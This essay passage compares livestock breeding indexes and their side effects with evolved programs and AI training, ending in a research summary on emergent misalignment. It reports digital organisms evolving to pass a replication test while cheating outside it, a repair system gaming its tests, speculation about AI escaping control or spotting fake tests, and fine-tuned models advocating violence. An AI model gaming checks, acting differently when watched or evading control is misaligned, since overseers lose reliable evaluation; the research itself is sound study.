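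British results are similar. British dairy farmers have had a fertility index since 2005. The Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), a public body that farmers fund through a levy, now publishes it. AHDB's *A positive outlook for dairy cow fertility* (2023) reports that the average calving interval fell from almost 425 days in the mid-2000s to about 395, while milk yields rose. AHDB's *The future is bright for dairy cow fertility* (2024) projected an average of 393 days for 2023 and a return to the mid-1990s level of 385 by 2029.

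No country kept a large unselected herd as a control, so nobody can say exactly how much of the recovery is genetic. The recovery does show that yield and fertility can improve together despite the negative genetic correlation between them. Fertility's heritability is only about 3%, but a bull can have thousands of daughters, and averaging their records reveals genetic differences that one cow's record would not.

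### What an index leaves out

Fertility was easier to select for because farmers already recorded inseminations and calvings. A trait that nobody records gets no weight, and a poorly recorded trait gets less influence than its value justifies. USDA calculates that feed efficiency should get 14.2% of the weight in the Holstein index. Its effective share is only 6.8% when breeders rank young bulls, because the estimates are based on feed records from just over 8,000 cows.

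Fertility records can be biased even when they are plentiful. A bull's most fertile daughters get pregnant first, so they are the first to calve and enter the data. His early fertility estimates are therefore too high, and they tend to fall as his other daughters calve. CDCB now waits until a cow is about 36 months old before using her fertility records, which gives the slower daughters time to calve.

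Welfare traits are often harder to record than fertility. Pigs in groups bite one another's tails and ears, but watching thousands of pigs to find the biters takes too much work. Hegedűs, Galoro Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic parameters and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs*, instead used damage scores from 33,329 pigs belonging to a breeding company. The heritability of damage was only 0.04 to 0.06, but they calculated that selecting the best 5% of pigs could still reduce it. However, the scores show only how badly each pig was bitten, so a breeder who used them would favour pigs that others bite less, and these pigs might bite just as much as before. To select against biting, the breeder would also need to estimate each pig's effect on its pen-mates.

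The weights also depend on genetic correlations, which selection and drift can change. If the genetic covariance in the imaginary herd moved from −10 to −12 and the farmer kept the old weights, fertility would fall by 0.14 per unit of selection intensity instead of staying level, and the yield gain would shrink from 1.41 to 1.13. Even regular re-estimation could miss a shift of this size.

The dollar values assigned to traits also change. VanRaden and Seykora valued one point of pregnancy rate at $17 over a cow's lifetime, whereas USDA now values it at $6, partly because some of the value is now counted under a separate trait, the chance of conceiving at each insemination. In 2025, USDA forecast that selection on the index would lower pregnancy rate by about 0.2 points per decade while raising milk yield by 1,537 pounds (697 kilograms) per lactation. The drop in pregnancy rate equals less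 than one extra day between calving and conception, the other fertility traits should improve, and the forecast predates the revised model. USDA also forecast a slight decline in the score for feet and legs, even though the index gives this trait a positive weight. This can happen to any trait with a low value.

### New goals and new side effects

Adding a trait to the index to protect it can also harm traits outside the index. Suppose resistance to some disease has no genetic covariance with yield but a covariance of −3 with fertility. Selecting on yield alone would leave resistance unchanged. Selecting on the index, with weights of 0.1 on yield and 0.2 on fertility, would reduce resistance by 0.2 × 3 ÷ 1.41, or 0.42, per unit of intensity.

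When pig breeders selected for larger litters, more piglets died around birth. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee's *Opinion on the Welfare Implications of Breeding and Breeding Technologies* (2012) reports that some companies responded by selecting for piglet survival as well. In dairy cattle, USDA's index gives early calving a positive value because heifers that calve younger cost less to raise. Early calving also brings more stillbirths, but the index includes those too, so breeders can at least weigh them against the savings.

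CDCB is cautious about new traits for a related reason. In August 2026 it published its first evaluations of calves' resistance to respiratory disease, which gave one bull an implausible 22%. It is revising the model and cited this result as a reason not to add new traits to the indexes immediately. The same update lowered estimates of productive life, although the fertility estimates that contribute to them had mostly risen. CDCB attributes the drop to changes in how much each trait counts in the calculation. Even the people who maintain an index of nearly 50 traits can be surprised by its results.

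### Dickerson's genetic slippage

Gains from selecting for several traits have often fallen short of forecasts. The American geneticist Gordon Dickerson called this "genetic slippage" in 1955. According to a biography from the American Society of Animal Science, he returned throughout his career to the question of why genetic improvement is slower than expected.

Hazel pointed out that selection for two traits first uses up the alleles that improve both. After that, total value may hardly improve, even though each trait still has plenty of genetic variance and a good measured heritability.

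Breeders may also select differently from how they intend. In a 1954 study of pigs, Dickerson and his colleagues developed a check for this called the "index in retrospect", which uses the parents that breeders actually chose to calculate the index that would have led to that choice. In the imaginary dairy herd, suppose the chosen parents exceed the average by 8 units in yield and 1 in fertility. Dividing by the phenotypic variances gives weights of 8 ÷ 100 = 0.08 for yield and 1 ÷ 25 = 0.04 for fertility. The farmer therefore gave fertility half the weight of yield, instead of twice the weight as intended. With these choices, fertility would fall by 0.6 units in the next generation instead of staying level.

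A farmer who likes the look of a bull, or who wants a record milk yield, is free to ignore the bull's overall score. VanRaden and Seykora suspected that breeders had given productive life less emphasis than the index recommended. Such departures from the index probably slowed the recovery of dairy fertility.

### Are breeding goals balanced now?

A broad index can limit harm only to the traits it covers, so AHDB overstates the case when it argues that such indexes have made it possible to avoid the unintended consequences of the past. But the industry has good evidence of improvement in the traits it measures. AHDB's *Historic genetic progress* reports that British cows' lifespan and udder health also declined under selection for milk and recovered after breeders began selecting for them. USDA expects selection on its index to improve resistance to mastitis and the survival of both cows and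 heifers. Teagasc, Ireland's agricultural research agency, is more modest in *Sustainable dairying with efficient and effective breeding programs*, which describes breeding for fertility as a success with more still to achieve.

In 2012 the Farm Animal Welfare Committee, which advised the British government, was also encouraged that many breeding goals included health. But it worried that breeders were applying genomic selection to easily measured production traits before they had good data on fitness. If so, faster selection would widen the gap between production and fitness. *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare* (van Marle-Köster and Visser, 2021) likewise identifies the accurate measurement of welfare traits as a limiting factor, and adds that the effects of earlier selection will take time to correct even where goals have become more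 balanced.

Animal welfare organisations think the breeding goals themselves are still wrong. Compassion in World Farming's *Selective Breeding* (2022) argues that high yields still contribute to lameness, mastitis and infertility in cows. It also reports that average pig litters have grown from nine piglets to 14 in Britain and 17 or 18 in Denmark, so piglets often outnumber the sow's working teats. English law bans farmers from keeping animals whose genes or physical characteristics give reason to expect harm to their health or welfare. Compassion in World Farming says that breeders widely ignore this rule and that the authorities don't enforce it.

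The two sides often use different baselines. The industry compares today's cows with those of the early 2000s, when fertility was near its worst. Compassion in World Farming compares a modern yield of over 7,000 litres a year with the roughly 1,000 a calf needs. Cows can be healthier than they were 20 years ago and still suffer from the effects of high yields. Even the mid-1990s fertility level that AHDB hopes to regain followed decades of selection for milk.

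They also disagree about what an index should maximise. Net Merit estimates a farmer's profit, and USDA states that the index gives animal welfare no monetary value of its own. Healthy cows are usually more profitable, so selecting on the index protects health to that extent. But if a painful condition costs the farmer little, the index gives almost no weight to avoiding it, even with perfect records. Society could set a higher value on avoiding such conditions or require a restricted index, but someone would have to pay for the lost production.

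It is uncertain how much production would be lost. Laying hens use calcium from their bones to make eggshells, and many suffer fractures. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee cites studies suggesting that breeders could select for stronger bones without reducing egg production. Compassion in World Farming quotes an earlier report in which the committee's predecessor doubted that hens could lay around 300 eggs and still have strong enough bones. Both could be right, because selection might strengthen bones without reducing egg production, but not by enough to prevent most fractures.

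## What breeding can and cannot say about evolved programs and trained AI

Programmers breed software too, and they run into some of the same problems as animal breeders. In evolutionary computation, they score each member of a population of programs or simulated creatures with a formula called a fitness function, make altered copies of the highest scorers, and repeat this for many generations. Like Wade's count of adult beetles, a fitness function is a selection criterion, so it favors anything that improves the score.

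### High scores without the intended ability

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of unexpected results, told by the researchers who obtained them. In one, Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that got high scores by standing still. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This time some creatures evolved a heavy head on top of a long pole. They couldn't jump either, but they scored nearly ten times better by kicking the foot of the pole off the ground and falling head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

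GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them, scores each version by the number of tests it passes. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The version that evolved always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order.

Charles Ofria studied self-copying digital organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Speeds held steady for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria varied the inputs, but organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying,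 so some of them passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each family line during the experiment itself.

Ofria deleted the organisms that replicated quickly in the test, so any that replicated quickly only outside it could survive without understanding the test. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such things happen, although they think badly specified fitness functions are probably the most common source of surprise in the field.

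### How training differs from breeding

Developers usually train modern AI systems, including chatbots, by a different method called gradient descent. A neural network computes its output using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. For each batch of training examples, the computer calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error.

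Training adjusts a single network, so there are no parents and no recombination. Gradient descent can change any weight the developer allows it to, so it isn't limited, as a breeder is, to variants the population already carries. Inbreeding and Robertson's limit therefore have no direct counterpart. Developers usually start with random weights and shuffle the examples, so two training runs can still differ by chance, much as replicate lines do. The developer also chooses the examples and the behaviour to reward.

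Side effects can still occur, because one weight can influence many outputs. Suppose a tiny model's tendency to give bad medical advice is s + m, and its tendency to give bad advice about car repairs is s + c, where s, m and c are weights. Training on bad medical advice might raise s and m by 0.1 each. The medical tendency then rises by 0.2 and the car-repair tendency by 0.1, although no example mentioned cars. For small steps, the general rule is roughly

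change in untrained behaviour = step size × sum over all weights of (effect on trained behaviour × effect on untrained behaviour)

The sum has the same role as the genetic covariance in Lande's equation. It can be negative, or zero if the contributions of shared weights cancel out. Unlike the covariance, which includes only loci at which the animals differ, the sum includes every weight that training can change.

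### Is natural selection or breeding the better comparison?

In the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use natural selection to argue that training won't reliably give AI the goals its developers want. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who want sex and rich food and are happy to use contraception.

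Some critics answer that selective breeding is the closer comparison, because developers choose the training conditions and what to reward. People bred dogs to live with people, and many breeds hardly ever attack anyone unprompted. The critics expect gradient descent to work even better, since it adjusts each weight directly and doesn't depend on useful mutations arising. They add that a language model, unlike a dog's genome, can represent an idea such as human welfare. They accept, however, that a model may represent what its developers want without acting on it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also prefers the breeding comparison. He thinks that people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human ability, but that the method might fail far beyond that range.

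Sceptics of this comparison point to traits that nobody monitors. A tiger's orange coat hides it from deer, which see orange and green as much the same, but makes it conspicuous to people. Selection by deer could not prevent this, and AI developers may similarly miss some of what their training changes. Breeders of pugs and bulldogs got dogs with breathing problems, even though they knew the species well. One reply is that neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, so they are unlikely to acquire a strange trait just because it fits the training data, but this is reassuring only if the simplest solution is also the one the developers want.

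Others defend the comparison with natural selection because circumstances can change after selection or training. Human desires evolved long before contraception existed, and a powerful AI might gain options it never had in training, such as escaping human control. Developers would struggle to test this by pretending to offer a model such power, because the model might treat the test as fake. But bred animals also face new circumstances. Companies select chickens on clean farms, for example, and sell them to ordinary ones. A change of circumstances is therefore a reason for caution whether AI training is compared to breeding or to natural selection.

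Dogs are also a favourable example, because people have domesticated only a few species. When Belyaev tried to repeat his fox experiment with otters, few of them bred. Controlling which animals breed does not guarantee control over side effects either. Broiler companies chose the parents in every generation and still produced lame birds.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) rejects natural selection as a guide to AI. Evolution shaped the brain's learning system, but each brain does its own learning. At two updates a second, a brain makes over a billion updates in 20 years, while evolution makes one. When the person dies, everything they have learned is lost except what they passed on through culture. Developers don't train AI this way. Pope also regards modern behaviour as the result of a new training run, because each brain learns afresh in the modern world.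 He therefore denies that modern people resemble a system trained in one environment and then used in another.

This weakens natural selection as evidence that AI training will go badly, but it doesn't show that training will go well. The analogy still has some force, because the genes that determine what a brain finds rewarding mostly come from ancestors who lived in very different conditions.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. They are responding to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that competition between AI systems is a form of natural selection and will favour selfish ones. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction, and people still decide which AI systems to develop and release. Selection can therefore favour obedience, as it has in many dogs. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated"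 doesn't mean safe, since an army could select AI systems for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerously selfish if they went feral, meaning they copied themselves and competed without human supervision.

An AI that understood the selection process might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what it is supposed to explain, and that nobody has given a compelling reason to expect selfishness to build up over many generations without developers responding. Ofria's organisms are a partial counterexample. Although they had no aims to hide, selection produced organisms that passed his test and copied themselves faster outside it. The counterexample is only partial because the organisms reproduced on their own, which made them closer to feral than domesticated.

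### Emergent misalignment

Pope expected that training a model to behave a certain way in one situation would mainly make it behave similarly in similar situations. Researchers have since measured how far such effects spread, and the effects they found are the closest counterpart in AI to a correlated response.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a narrow set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples was a request for computer code answered with insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated the eradication of humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

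Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with eight open-ended questions from the original study, and have another language model score the answers. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and fine-tuned controls on good answers in the same fields. The first group gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time and the controls at most 0.4%, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and three other models, and alignment scores fell in every case.

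Not every model is so susceptible. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models and reports that it was more severe in larger ones. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on 13 sets of training data and found no clear relationship with size. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The lowest score may reflect a fine-tuning method that left much of that model unchanged. Studies have used different models, training data and scoring, so it is hard to say why they disagree about size.

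Models with the same overall misalignment rate can also differ widely in particular behaviours. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). They compared pairs of fine-tuned models that had the same misalignment rate on the standard questions. On the behaviour where a pair differed most, the gap was typically 0.28, about four times what measurement error would produce. But they ran each combination of model and training data only once, so some of these differences could come from chance in training, just as a single pair of selected lines can differ through drift.

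### Forecasting how far it spreads

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether the rate of unsafe answers on the trained subject predicts the rate on other subjects. They converted each percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. On this scale, the results for each pair of subjects fell roughly on a straight line:

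position on new subject = a + b × position on trained subject

The slope, b, measures how strongly the behaviour carries over. Different models followed much the same line, and changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along it. When used to predict the results of a model left out of the calculation, the line typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% in sycophancy. These are good forecasts by the standards of correlated responses, but they require earlier fine-tuning results for the same two subjects, so a line for medicine and home repairs cannot be used to predict behaviour in a subject that nobody has tested.

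Changing which part of the model they trained did alter the slope. A network processes text through a series of layers. When the team fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the slope for home-repair advice was 0.63 if they trained only the first three layers and 0.37 if they trained only the last three. If the rate of unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 84%, a home-repair rate that started at 16% would rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. Training only the last layers is like training m in the toy model while leaving the shared weight s mostly alone. Sycophancy, however, spread almost completely whichever layers they trained.

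### What causes the spread

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a tool that separates a network's internal activity into patterns called features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed them. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in other models. Strengthening one of them raised a well-behaved model's misalignment rate to 62%, higher than any of their harmful training data had produced, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

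Much of the machinery behind emergent misalignment seems to exist before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared separately fine-tuned models and ranked their attention heads, components that pass information between words, by how strongly they were connected with misalignment. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were in the same locations in every model.

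These findings help explain how bad behaviour spreads, but not why some training data triggers it. Even data that isn't harmful can do so. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on incorrect answers to mathematics problems. When the mathematics was slightly wrong, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned; when it was absurdly wrong, over 60% were. After fine-tuning, the model gave wrong answers in its own words but still assigned a higher probability to the right ones in multiple-choice questions. The team suspects that this conflict between what a model states and what it internally treats as true causes the misalignment.

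They tested the idea with 12 false claims about current events, each presented in two ways. One set of training examples came from instructions to assert the claim and never admit it was false, and the other came from a description of a world in which the claim was true. The second version produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 claims, and the model usually ended up treating the claim as true. This supports the team's explanation, but the two versions also differed in wording, so belief may not be the only cause. A filter for harmful content flagged at most 2.2% of each data set, so developers could easily miss the danger.

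### Prevention

Early results on prevention were encouraging. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on about 200 good examples removed the misalignment on their test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that models usually learn the intended task before they become misaligned, so stopping training early avoids misalignment in most cases and keeps over 90% of task performance.

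This is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that less training mainly moves a model back along the same line, because near 100%, a small loss on the trained subject can bring a large improvement elsewhere. With a slope of 0.63, reducing the trained behaviour from 98% to 90% would cut the rate on another subject from 30% to about 16%.

A model can also pass the standard tests and still be misaligned in particular situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate was 22% when the team asked for answers to the same questions formatted as code. Models fine-tuned on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations also gave misaligned answers to prompts that resembled code. Similarly,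 tests on clean farms can miss weaknesses in broilers.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same problem with inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as a statement that the user wants insecure code. This prevented misalignment on the standard questions, but the added instruction or harmless ones with a similar form could bring it back. The methods still often reduce misalignment when such triggers are present.

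Changing the original training data may not be enough to prevent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study that tried four versions of the pretraining data, the huge body of text a model first learns from. With each version, models still became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. Training only the later layers looks more promising when the fine-tuning data contains unsafe advice, but this method would also have to pass tests with prompts that resemble the training data.

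### How far the likeness to pleiotropy goes

The comparison with pleiotropy is useful because a model's shared internal features influence its answers on many subjects, so changing them for one purpose can affect others. Researchers can test this more directly than most breeders, by strengthening a single feature without changing the rest of the model. Guerrero‐Bosagna and colleagues could not do the equivalent in junglefowl, so they could not tell pleiotropy from linkage. The slope of Mukherjee and colleagues' line also resembles a realised genetic correlation, because both are calculated from observed responses.

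But a feature is a pattern that researchers extract from a network, and unlike an allele, it has no frequency in a population. Genetic correlations change partly because selection and drift alter allele frequencies, and a single network has no such process. Training could still change how behaviours are connected, but breeding theory doesn't predict when or how.

Two sets of training examples that teach a language model the same behaviour can also have very different side effects because they imply different reasons for it. Betley and colleagues found no emergent misalignment on the standard questions when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for educational purposes, although Dubiński and colleagues later found some with prompts that resembled those requests. Genetics has no parallel to this, since an allele that enlarges a chicken's breast muscle has the same effects whatever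 the breeder's reason for selecting it.
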